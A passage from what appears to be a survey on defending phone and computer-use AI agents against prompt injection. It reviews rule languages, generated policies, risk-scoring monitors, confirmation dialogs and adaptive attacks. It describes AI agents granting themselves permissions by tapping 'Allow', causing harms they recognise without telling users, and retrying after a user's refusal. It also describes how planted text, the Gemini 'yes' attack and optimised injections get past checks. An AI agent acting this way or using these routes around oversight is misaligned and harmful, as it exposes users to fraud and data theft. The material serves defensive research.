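- **A model's judgement.** A model examines each proposed action and estimates whether it is safe.

The previous section's rules about where data comes from also check actions, but the rules in this section depend mainly on the action and its input values.

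### One rule for the electricity bill

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a small language for writing rules about function calls. Each rule allows or forbids a named function and sets conditions on its inputs, such as that an input appears on a list, matches a pattern or stays below a limit. Code applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. A blocked call can end the task, go to the user for a decision, or return an error so that the agent can try something else.

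In a simplified version of this notation, a rule for the electricity bill might be:

```
allow pay(payee, account, amount)
    when payee == "City Electric"
    and account == "20417756"     # the account paid last month
    and amount <= 150
otherwise ask the user
```

The next table shows how the rule would treat five payments.

| Proposed payment | What happens | Is this the right result? |
|---|---|---|
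| £82 to the usual account | The payment runs | Yes |
| £82 to the fraudster's account | The user decides | Yes |
| £82 to the company's genuine new account | The user decides | Yes, although it delays a genuine payment |
| £190 to the usual account after a cold winter | The user decides | No, the bill is genuine and the account is familiar |
| £82 to the usual account for a second time | The payment runs | No, the user has already paid |

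The rule catches the changed account, which got past the typed inputs and scanners in earlier sections. It works no matter how convincing the email is, because the code never reads it.

The duplicate payment gets through because the rule checks each call separately. *Sapien* (2026) argues that such rules are too loose and that a policy should also depend on earlier steps. For the electricity bill, the policy could allow one payment per task.

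The leaking message needs a separate rule about what it may contain. This rule could accept only a fixed sentence with a single number, such as "Your half of the electricity bill is £41." The rule should also limit the number to £75, half the maximum payment, or the agent could put the user's bank balance there. These limits would prevent most leaks, but they would also stop the agent from adding a harmless "thanks".

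### Who writes the rules

A bank, a phone maker, an agent developer and a user might all want to set rules. Progent lets each of them add fixed rules with a different priority. Lower-priority rules can add restrictions but cannot permit anything that a higher-priority rule forbids. A bank could therefore set a maximum payment that neither the user's settings nor a generated rule could raise.

Fixed rules are hard to write for an agent that does many jobs. *Sapien* gives the example of a function that sends money. The function is appropriate when the user asks for a refund, but it would be theft if the agent used it while summarising her inbox. A single rule for both tasks would have to either allow the theft or block the refund.

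*Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes a separate set of fixed rules for each user intention. Developers, or models that assist them, write the rules while building the system, so they have to anticipate what users will ask for. This is feasible for common requests, such as paying a bill, but less so for unusual ones.

### Rules written for each task

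Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, have a model write the rules when the user makes a request. Their system, Conseca, works in four steps:

1. The developer decides which information the rule writer may trust. In the prototype, this includes the user's name, known email addresses, file names and the date, but not the contents of emails.
2. A model reads the request, the trusted information and the descriptions of the available functions. It writes a rule for each function, with a reason in plain language.
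3. The user or an expert can review the rules before the agent starts.
4. Code checks each proposed action against the rules. If it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason so that the agent can try another approach.

Like CaMeL's planner, the rule writer never receives text planted in the emails. In one example, the user asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The generated rules let the agent send email only from the user, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. They forbid it from deleting any email.

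Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype on a Linux computer with 20 tasks involving files and email. The table gives the average number of tasks completed over five trials.

| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Denied inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed rules that allow everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed rules that forbid any change | 0.0 | Yes |
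| Generated rules | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column is based on a single planted email with instructions to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to another address. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort her email. With generated rules, the system denied forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in her urgent emails. The rules can therefore adapt to the request, but a test with one email is weak evidence of how often they would stop an attack.

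In the electricity bill example, the quality of the rule depends on what information the developer trusts. If the rule writer has access to the user's saved payees, it could produce a rule like the one above. If it has only the words "Pay the electricity bill in my email", it lacks the account number, so it must either allow payments to any account or block the payment. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the rule writer cannot predict actions that depend on data it is not allowed to read.

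### When a generated rule is wrong

A generated rule that is too strict may stop the agent from finishing its task. Conseca blocked some harmless but unnecessary steps, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it, and the prototype's basic agent could not work around the blocks. The rule for urgent emails is also too strict, because it would block a reply to an urgent message unless the subject line contained the word "urgent".

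A rule that is too loose is more dangerous because nobody may notice until an attack succeeds. The same email rule looks for "@work.com" in the recipient's address, but the published version does not require the address to end there. Code enforcing it would accept every address at "work.com.example.net", a domain that could belong to someone else. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest replacing such patterns with a simpler rule language.

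Progent also uses a model to write rules for each task, and it can revise them as the agent learns more. This helps with tasks that the agent cannot plan in advance, but a revision may be based on an email that contains planted text. Shi and colleagues therefore compare the old and new rules before applying a revision. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when:

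*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Without approval, a revised policy cannot allow anything that the current policy blocks. A solver, a program that decides logical questions, compares the two policies. If the revision adds permissions, the user can approve or reject it, or a setting can accept or reject all such requests automatically.

This would stop planted text from quietly giving the agent permission to forward the user's mailbox, but it could still fail on the changed account. Suppose the first rule allows a payment to any account because the user did not name one. After reading the fraudulent email, the model might restrict the rule to the account number in that email. Progent would apply the new rule without asking anyone because it allows fewer payments, even though the comparison cannot show that the account number is correct. The only permitted account would then be the fraudster's.

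Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both for the agent and for writing the rules. They left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, which Progent does not try to prevent. The attack success rate, as a share of attacked runs, depended on how they handled changes to the rules:

| How the system handled changes to the rules | Attack success rate |
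|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| Rules stay as first written | 2.5% |
| System accepts every change | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first rules and every addition | 0% |

Progent kept utility close to that of the undefended agent. Only 6% of the proposed changes added permissions, so a person reviewing the additions would have few to read. The 0% result assumes a security-conscious reviewer, for example one who would never allow payments without restricting the recipient.

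On Agent Security Bench, the generated rules reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues could reduce the rate to zero with handwritten rules, because they knew which tools to trust. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, which are easy to get wrong, and that planted text in a tool's output may cause an update to loosen the rules.

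### What a tap means

Progent's rules, like CaMeL's, need named inputs, so Progent does not support graphical interfaces. A screen-driven agent proposes something like `tap(540, 1820)`, which might confirm a payment in the bank app or open a photo in the chat app. Even if the check has access to the button's label, "Confirm", the label does not show what the user is confirming. The agent may have entered the account number several steps earlier, on another page.

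Shi and colleagues suggest that a future version could restrict an agent's clicks to the part of the screen occupied by an approved app. This would limit which app the agent can use, but it would not help the check identify who is about to receive a payment.

A phone system can recover the missing details by querying the app about what a tap will do, as VeriSafe Agent does, or by having a model infer the effect from the screen, as CORA does.

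### VeriSafe Agent: asking the app

*Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriSafe Agent, which is designed to catch mistakes before they take effect. App developers must describe the parts of their app that matter for checking, such as a payment's payee and amount. They also add code that intercepts a tap and reports what it would change before the app acts on it.

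For the electricity bill, the process would be roughly as follows:

1. A model translates the user's request into logical conditions, using the descriptions that the bank supplied. One might be `PaymentDetails(payee = "City Electric") → Pay`, which means that the payee must be City Electric before the agent can pay.
2. Code checks the syntax. Another model translates the conditions back into ordinary language, and a third compares the result with the original request.
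3. When the agent enters a payee, the app reports the new value and code tests the condition. If the value is wrong, the agent receives a warning. It can repeat the action and proceed, because the wrong value may be a temporary step towards the right one.
4. When the agent taps the payment button, it must mark the action as critical. Code then requires every condition for the payment to be true, and blocks the tap if any is false.

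The check would use the payee held in the bank app, so an overlay showing a false name would not affect it. However, the user's request mentions neither the account number nor the amount, so the generated conditions cannot check them, and a separate fixed rule would have to.

Lee, Im and colleagues tested the system on 300 user instructions across 18 apps. The recorded actions matched the instruction in half of the cases, and in the other half the researchers altered the instruction so that the actions no longer matched. The best version, which had a stored list of conditions likely to be relevant, gave the right verdict in 98.3% of cases. It wrongly flagged about 4 of the 150 correct runs and missed about 1 of the 150 incorrect ones. Without the list, accuracy was 94.3%.

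VeriSafe Agent's advantage over a model's judgement was clearest on the harder tasks, which took 19 steps on average. A model that reviewed each action beforehand caught many errors, but it also flagged 60% of the correct runs. Without feedback, the agent being checked completed 10 of 25 difficult tasks. With VeriSafe Agent's feedback, it completed 9 of the 15 it had failed, or 13 with the stored list. Feedback from the reviewing models did not help it complete any of those 15.

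VeriSafe Agent also adds little delay as tasks get longer, because it runs the models at the start and uses ordinary code for the later checks. Reviewing every step with a model roughly doubled the agent's total cost.

These results measure protection against accidental errors, since the test contained no attacks. An attacker could exploit at least two parts of the design:

- **The agent decides which actions are critical.** If planted text persuaded it not to mark a payment, the stricter check would not run. The weaker check would issue a warning and let the agent continue if it tried again. The app or the phone should mark payments instead, much as Apple's schemas attach risk information to an action.
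- **Text matching is approximate.** The prototype treats two pieces of text as equivalent if a model gives them a similarity score of at least 0.7. This is useful for dates written in different ways, but it might accept a fraudulent payee with a similar name. Account numbers need an exact match.

The system also depends on app makers to add annotations, because without them it would have no conditions to check. Lee, Im and colleagues estimate that each app would need about ten extra lines of code. They annotated the screens of the commercial apps in the test by hand because they did not have the source code.

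OS-Sentinel combines formal checks with a model that assesses the context of an action. In principle, the formal checks can enforce clear limits, while the model can assess risks that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a message reveals something private. An attack that misleads the agent may also mislead this model, so the model's approval should not override a failed formal check.

### CORA: limiting the rate of harmful actions

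*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to estimate the risk of each proposed action, so app makers do not have to add anything. The model, called the Guardian, gives the action a risk score between 0 and 1 based on the user's request, the current screen and the recent history. If the score is low enough, the action runs. Otherwise a second model explains the risk and chooses whether to ask the user, send the agent back to reconsider or stop.

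The system keeps the user's original request fixed throughout the task and treats all text on the screen as evidence, not as instructions. An email that says "the user has changed her mind" should therefore not change the goal the Guardian checks each action against. This protection still depends on the Guardian interpreting the evidence correctly.

A raw score of 0.2 does not mean that one in five such actions is harmful, because models can be badly calibrated. CORA therefore chooses the cut-off with a method called conformal risk control. It needs a set of *n* example actions that people have labelled harmful or harmless. For any cut-off τ, let *H*(τ) be the number of harmful examples that score τ or less and would therefore run. CORA chooses the highest cut-off that satisfies:

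(*H*(τ) + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the user's chosen limit on harmful actions. With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the software could allow at most 9 of the harmful examples to run, because (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 1%. With fewer than 99 examples, no cut-off could satisfy a 1% limit.

The method guarantees that, on average, no more than a share α of future proposed actions will be both harmful and carried out automatically. This is weaker than it may sound:

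- **The share is of all proposed actions.** Feng and colleagues describe a 1% limit as meaning that at most 1% of automatic actions are harmful. But if only half of the proposed actions run automatically, the formula allows up to 2% of those to be harmful.
- **Harmful actions may already be rare.** If only 9 of the 999 examples are harmful, CORA could let every action run and still meet the 1% limit.
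- **Tasks contain many actions.** At 30 actions per task, a 1% limit permits an average of up to three harmful actions in every ten tasks.
- **All harms count equally.** Paying a fraudster counts the same as any other action that the labellers marked as harmful.

A user who wants real protection for payments would need a much lower limit, preferably a separate one for payments, and many more labelled examples.

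The guarantee also assumes that the examples and the future actions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. This assumption can fail in ordinary use, when an app changes its design or the user installs a new app. CORA can partly compensate by giving more weight to examples from apps that are more common in use than in the example set, but this cannot help with an app that has no examples.

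An attacker breaks the assumption by choosing screens that mislead the Guardian. For instance, a fraudster might try many versions of a payment request until one receives a low score, then send that version to thousands of people. The labelled examples were not selected this way, so they no longer represent what the agent will face. The Guardian may still catch some of these attacks, but the stated limit no longer applies, and adding more ordinary examples would not restore it.

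Feng and colleagues also created Phone-Harm, a benchmark with 150 harmful tasks and 150 harmless ones, in which people labelled the harm at each step. They report that CORA met its risk target and balanced safety, task completion and interruptions better than the alternatives. They also tested it on two existing benchmarks, including MobileRisk from the OS-Sentinel project. Phone-Harm's harmful tasks include misuse by the user, planted instructions and the agent's own mistakes, so an overall score does not show how well CORA resists attackers.

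### When an approved call changes its meaning

A check can reach the right decision and still fail if something changes before the action runs. Checking the screen again just before a tap deals with changes to the screen. With function calls, the software that carries out a call can change while the call's name and inputs stay the same.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found a real tool for creating GitHub repositories whose default privacy setting differs between versions. If an agent doesn't specify whether a new repository should be private, version 1.3.0 makes it public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. If the agent makes its request under 1.4.0 and the operator goes back to 1.3.0 while the request is waiting for approval, the approved call would publish the user's code. A rule that checks only the call's name and inputs would not catch this, because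 both stay the same.

The researchers reproduced this kind of failure with a test tool, a commercially hosted model and an approval step. They changed the tool's default recipient while 12 calls were waiting for permission, and all 12 used the new default.

A payment function could have the same weakness. If the agent leaves out how often to pay, one version of the bank app might make a single payment and the next might set up a monthly one. A simple precaution is to fill in every optional input before the check. In the GitHub example, a call that explicitly set the repository to private had the same effect in both versions.

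Kim and Kang propose a stronger safeguard that records which version of the tool the agent was using when it formed the call. The call can run on a different version only if the system has already approved that version for that call. Before approving it, the system analyses the tool's code and checks that the call's effects would stay within what the user authorised.

They tested this on six approved calls after replacing GitHub's version 1.4.0 with 1.3.0. Three calls specified a private repository and three left the setting out.

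| Rule for waiting calls | Explicitly private calls completed | Calls with no setting completed | Calls that would create a public repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run only on the original version | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Allow the replacement version for every call | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Check each call's effects | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The final identity check added about 0.3 milliseconds on a single computer. The full system added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call on a group of cloud machines, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. Preparation is the larger burden, because experts have to describe how to analyse each tool's code. The experiments covered tool servers, so developers would still need to adapt and test the method for functions that phone apps declare.

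### Choosing between the three kinds of check

The next table compares how the three kinds of check are likely to perform.

| | Fixed rules | Generated rules | A model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks | Harm that the rules permit, such as a duplicate payment | The same, and anything a badly written rule lets through | Attacks that look reasonable to the model |
| Wrongly blocked actions | Legitimate exceptions, such as an unusually high bill | Steps that the rule writer did not expect | Potentially many on long tasks, as in the VeriSafe Agent comparison |
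| Delay | Very small | A model call at the start, and more if the rules change | A model call at each step |
| Unfamiliar apps | No useful rules until someone writes them | Possible if the app describes its functions or states | Possible on any screen, but accuracy may fall |

Some of the tests behind these judgements measured how systems handle honest mistakes, and others measured how they handle deliberate attacks. A low error rate on honest mistakes does not predict how well a system will withstand attacks, so the next table separates the two kinds of evidence.

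| System | Evidence on accidental errors | Evidence on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | None reported separately | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, with every rule change accepted |
| Conseca | None reported separately | One planted email, in several tasks |
| VeriSafe Agent | Missed about 1 in 150 incorrect runs and flagged about 4 in 150 correct ones | None |
| CORA | Phone-Harm includes the agent's mistakes | Phone-Harm includes planted instructions, but combines them with other harms |

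A fixed rule is best for paying the electricity bill, because the user pays the same company regularly and a mistake could be expensive. A generated rule could restrict the message's recipient to the flatmate and its content to the amount she owes. A model's judgement is most useful in apps that offer no functions or descriptions to check. The model should only be able to add restrictions, so that a deceptive email cannot lead it to approve a payment that the fixed rule has blocked.

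## Asking the user to confirm

When a rule requires the user to confirm a payment, their answer is the last check before the money is sent. Current products depend heavily on this step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 agent systems in production and found that all of them involve a person in security, through approvals, limits on what the agent can access, or written policies.

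A confirmation protects the user only if it meets three conditions:

- **It shows the real action.** The payee, account number and amount in the dialog come from the pending call itself, because the agent's description of the call may be wrong.
- **Neither the attacker nor the agent can alter or answer it.** The phone's system draws the dialog, no other app can cover it, and only the user can respond.
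- **The approval covers that action alone.** If the account number changes, or the agent tries to pay a second time, the phone asks again.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) tested the first condition by showing the same reviewer two kinds of display. In one set of attacks, the reviewer was fooled every time by a summary that the attacker could forge, but stopped every attack when shown the true action. The display also needs enough detail. In another attack, the task named "Sarah" and the attacker used an address that began with "sarah", a difference that a dialog showing only "Send to Sarah?" would hide.

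The second condition matters on phones because agents already answer pop-ups. In *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), agents working in a calendar app were shown a request for access to the phone's location. The Gemini agent tapped "Allow" in all 14 runs, the Qwen agent in 11, the Doubao agent in 7 and the GPT agent in 6. An agent that grants permissions to continue its task might tap "Confirm" for the same reason.

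The agent's model should not decide when to ask. *SEAM* (2026) found that computer-use agents often recognise a harm on the screen and cause it anyway. Across three sets of runs, they did this without telling the user in 14.5% to 76.7% of cases, and told the user in at most 1.6%.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) connects the third condition to "approval laundering", in which the user approves one action and the software carries out another. The paper recommends checking again if any input changes after the review. A payment approval should also expire after one use, because AGATE's default of three uses would let an agent pay the same bill three times.

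### A "yes" to the wrong question

Google's Gemini voice assistant once accepted "yes" as consent to an action that the user did not know about. The security company SafeBreach describes the attack in *Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026). It worked as follows:

1. The attacker sent a message containing planted instructions, which appeared on the phone as a notification.
2. The user asked Gemini to read her notifications aloud.
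3. The planted text made Gemini ask two questions. One sought permission for an action, such as opening a smart window, but it was in a language she did not understand or in link text that the voice skipped. The other was harmless, such as whether she was still there.
4. She said "yes" to the harmless question, and Gemini treated her answer as permission for the action.

Google had already blocked a simpler version of the attack, which planted instructions for Gemini to act the next time the user said "yes" or "thanks". SafeBreach's researcher inferred from his own tests that the new safeguard checked whether "yes" made sense as a reply to Gemini's last output. The attack passed this check because that output did contain the request for permission.

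All three conditions failed. The user did not perceive the real action, and her "yes" was not tied to one particular request. The main failure was that the attacker could write the question and so hide the real request behind a harmless one.

The researcher used the same method to save a false name in Gemini's long-term memory and to schedule a daily reading of the user's messages. These demonstrations do not show how often the attack would work.

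SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025, and on 14 November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. TechRadar's *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* says the fix was on Google's servers, so users had nothing to install. A classifier tries to catch the planted text, but it does not tie the user's "yes" to a particular action. In a stronger design, fixed code would write the question from the pending call and accept only an answer to that question. For serious actions, the phone could also require a tap on a system dialog.

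### What phone assistants ask

Google's *Android Computer Control* describes a framework for assistants that manufacturers install on their phones. When an assistant first tries to operate an app, Android displays a system dialog requesting the user's permission. A session can cover up to six apps, which run one after another.

This dialog meets the second condition better than a question in the chat, but it covers access to an app, not a particular payment. For transactions, the framework lets the assistant hand control to the user, but the assistant still has to detect when this is needed.

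Google's help page for Gemini's screen automation describes several kinds of control:

| Situation | What Gemini does |
|---|---|
| Starting a task | May show a plan for the user to review |
| Sending a message or changing a delivery address | Aims to ask for confirmation |
| Entering a password or payment details, signing in, creating an account or finalising a transaction | May pause and hand over control |
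| Working through the task | Lets the user watch live, stop the task or take over |

Gemini continues the task in the background if the user closes the chat, so she supervises it live only if she chooses to watch. Google does show a notification that she cannot dismiss while Gemini is operating an app. It also plans to list which assistants were active over the previous 24 hours and which apps they used. That list would help her investigate a bad payment afterwards, but it would not prevent one.

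Google's statements about purchases are inconsistent. *Task Assistance with Gemini* tells buyers that Gemini never spends money until they have reviewed the details and tapped to confirm. It is safer to rely on the help page, which lists completing a purchase without permission among Gemini's possible mistakes and holds the user responsible for unexpected purchases.

App developers can add their own confirmations to those Siri requests based on its risk estimates, according to *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an answer on Apple's developer site. In another answer, *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an Apple engineer writes that Siri "may" automatically ask the user to confirm actions with side effects, such as deletions. Because Siri may not ask, a bank should request confirmation itself, using Apple's *requestConfirmation()* to display a prompt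 before the action runs.

Some makers exclude risky apps altogether. In December 2025, WeChat logged out people who used ByteDance's Doubao assistant on a new Nubia phone, as Li, Lv and Zheng (2025) reported in *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*. ByteDance then suspended the assistant's use of banking and payment apps. According to PANews, ByteDance called this a precaution and said sensitive operations already required the user's authorisation. Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance's AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) lists rewards and gaming as other restricted areas. Excluding payment apps prevents fraudulent payments more reliably than asking the user to confirm them, but the user then has to make legitimate payments herself.

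### How often people notice

People are poor at noticing when an agent is working against them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 participants complete realistic tasks with a compromised agent. The nine scenarios included handling email and choosing a job candidate. Only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly. Security warnings often increased participants' trust in the agent. The researchers conclude that a warning should interrupt the user and make its claim easy to check.

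Other studies point the same way, although they cover programming, desktop and browser work:

- In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent. They were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible error.
- *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they read a computer-use agent's record of its steps.
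- *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people complete eight web tasks alone and eight while supervising an agent. According to Hossain and colleagues, supervision helped people avoid manipulative pages but narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

Hossain and colleagues tested four designs for the confirmation dialog with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one design and judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoices. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so the user can't tell from the request that anything is wrong.

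| What the dialog showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Inputs, the user's restriction and a full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the action's effect and its source stated together | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

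Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After adjustment, the last design reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% credible interval ranges from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

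The statements in the dialogs were always correct, but in a separate test, the software that would have to produce them missed 13 of 120 violations. A real dialog could therefore omit the problem and falsely reassure the user.

### What repeated requests do

Asking the user more often gives her more chances to stop an attack, but may also teach her to approve without reading. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying travel insurance or reading bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task.

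| Design | Average requests | Unrequested actions that ran | Average time, including setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142.1 s |
| A model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 120.0 s |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 148 of 245 (60.4%) | 128.8 s |

Asking less often did not make people more careful. In the third design, participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the system asked them about. These approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 actions that ran.

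Accurately describing each action in the dialogs, including the data, recipient or amount, did not by itself prevent the approvals. However, the assistant was overstepping its task, not carrying out an attack, and some participants may have wanted the insurance. The three designs also differed in several ways, and Yan assigned some later recruits only to the third. A session of about 11 minutes is weak evidence of how people behave after months of requests.

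The best evidence on longer use comes from people who review code written by agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that the approval rate for agent-written code rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a reviewer's experience. The code changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code declined over the same period. Reviewers may have become less attentive, but they may also have learned when to trust the agents.

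Confirmation can fail because users turn it off or because the request tells them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents with coding agents and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on their files. These are reports of failures, so they don't measure how often approval works.

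In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) studied five commercial chat, desktop and browser agents. Most either interrupted the user often or relied on a model whose decisions the user could not easily inspect or control.

### Testing the changed account

Suppose the fraudulent email has led the agent to propose a payment to a new account. A basic dialog might ask:

```
Pay £82 to City Electric, account 58301946?
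[Cancel]  [Pay]
```

The dialog could meet all three conditions and still fail. It shows the true account number, but few people remember their electricity company's account number, and the name and amount look right. A better dialog would supply the missing comparison:

```
City Electric: the account number has changed

New account:     58301946, from an email received today
Last payment:    20417756, paid by you last month
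The company has not confirmed the change.

[Do not pay]  [Check with the company]  [Pay £82]
```

The second dialog gives her a reason to stop. The bank would have to supply the previous account from its own records, and the phone would need a record of where the new number came from. If either is missing, the dialog should mark it as missing, because a blank line could make a suspicious payment look routine.

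No study described here tested this attack. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that the second dialog would work better, but their best design still let through almost a quarter of unsafe requests. Half of the requests in that study were unsafe. A user who sees one fraud among hundreds of genuine bills may pay less attention. The dialog also cannot show whether the change is genuine, so the phone should block the payment until the user has checked with the company, using contact details from an earlier bill.

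The same approach helps with the leaking message. If the confirmation shows the full text of the message, the user can see that it includes the bank balance, which they couldn't tell from "Send a message to your flatmate?"

### Which actions deserve a request

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that designers should choose a form of oversight, which need not be the same, for each of payments, deletions, credentials, permission changes and outgoing messages. The options include having the user review the plan, confirm a step or take over. Asking the user is most useful when the action could do serious harm and the user knows something that the software does not. If a rule can settle the matter, asking uses up the user's attention for no benefit.

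For the electricity bill, that might mean:

| Proposed action | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the usual account once, within the usual range | Allow | A fixed rule can check every value |
| Pay the usual account an unusually high amount | Ask, and show earlier bills | The user may know why the bill is high |
| Pay a new account | Block until the user has checked with the company, then ask | The loss may be permanent |
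| Send the flatmate a fixed sentence with half the bill | Allow | A rule limits the recipient and the content |
| Send the flatmate any other text | Ask, and show the whole message | The text could contain private information |
| Read the bank balance to include it in the message | Block | The task does not require it |

The user should not be asked about the last row. When Yan's participants had to approve every action, 12 of 34 let the assistant read their bank transactions even though the task did not require it. In an ordinary month, the user would receive no requests, compared with up to eight under IsolateGPT's protocol and at least one under a strict taint rule.

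The request must also come before the action takes effect. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most current agents finish the task and then leave the user to check the result, which is too late for a payment. The screen may not show which tap completes an action. *MobileGrail* (2026) gives an example from Dropbox, where tapping "Delete link" opens a confirmation dialog but tapping "Share" after choosing a recipient shares the file immediately. An agent's software should therefore ask before any tap that might be final, rather than rely on the app to ask.

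A refusal also has to stay in force for the rest of the task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests from an agent, which then tried another approach. If the user refuses to pay the new account, the phone should block every further payment to it during the task, whichever app or function the agent tries.

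## Testing combined defences against attackers who adapt

No single defence described so far stops all three attacks on the electricity bill, so a phone would need several. Most of the tests in earlier sections used attacks that researchers had written in advance, but a real attacker can study the defence, try an attack, see why it failed and revise the attack.

### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

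A fixed set of attacks may be too weak to test a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried AgentDojo's standard planted text on an agent that used GPT-5 Mini and had no added defence. The text never worked, so adding a defence that did nothing would also have given an attack success rate of 0%. A program that kept revising the text succeeded against the same agent in 75% of cases.

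Developers also tend to know the public attack sets. Some train their detectors on similar examples or adjust a prompt until the known attacks stop working. A low attack success rate (ASR) may then show only that the defence recognises known attacks.

### Eight defences, before and after the attacker adapts

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases from InjecAgent, the benchmark that places instructions in tool output. Seven were runtime defences: two detectors, a filter for text that reads like gibberish, a warning, delimiters, repeating the task, and paraphrasing the outside content. The eighth was extra training for the model.

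For each defence, the researchers used software to optimise the planted text until it steered the agent and, where necessary, got past the detector. They assumed the attacker had full access to the agent's model, the defence and the prompts.

Every defence failed in more than half the cases once the attacker adapted. The table gives averages across the defences. The researchers did not test delimiters or repetition on the Llama agent because its built-in message format already separated tool output from the rest of the context.

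| Attack and model | ASR, no defence | ASR, defended, original attack | ASR, defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm, Vicuna-7B | 62% | 39% | 90% |
| Direct harm, Llama3-8B | 14% | 5% | 87% |
| Data theft, Vicuna-7B | 50% | 33% | 68% |
| Data theft, Llama3-8B | 4% | 2% | 57% |

The paper prints 40% for the undefended Llama agent in the data theft tests, but only 4% fits its other results.

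One detector flagged 61 of the 100 original attacks. After the attackers adapted, it flagged 1 attack on the Vicuna agent and 10 on the Llama agent.

Data theft was harder because the agent had to take two steps, first reading the private data and then sending it. The researchers optimised the text only for the first step, and the second step's success rate rose much less than the first's. The leaking message also needs two steps, but an attacker could optimise for both.

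Both models are small and old, and few attackers would have full access to a commercial phone agent. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence by itself and did not measure its effect on ordinary tasks.

### Twelve defences and a larger budget

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used stronger models and did not always need access to the models' internals. They tested 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against users who try to make a model produce harmful content.

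In the AgentDojo tests, one model proposed text to plant, the software ran the agent on it, and another model scored how close the attack came to succeeding. The software then revised the most promising attempts, with a limit of 800 attempts per case. The next table shows the results on 80 cases from the Slack, travel and workspace tasks. "Fixed" means AgentDojo's standard attack, and "adaptive" means this automated search.

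| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Delimiters (Spotlighting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the task | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
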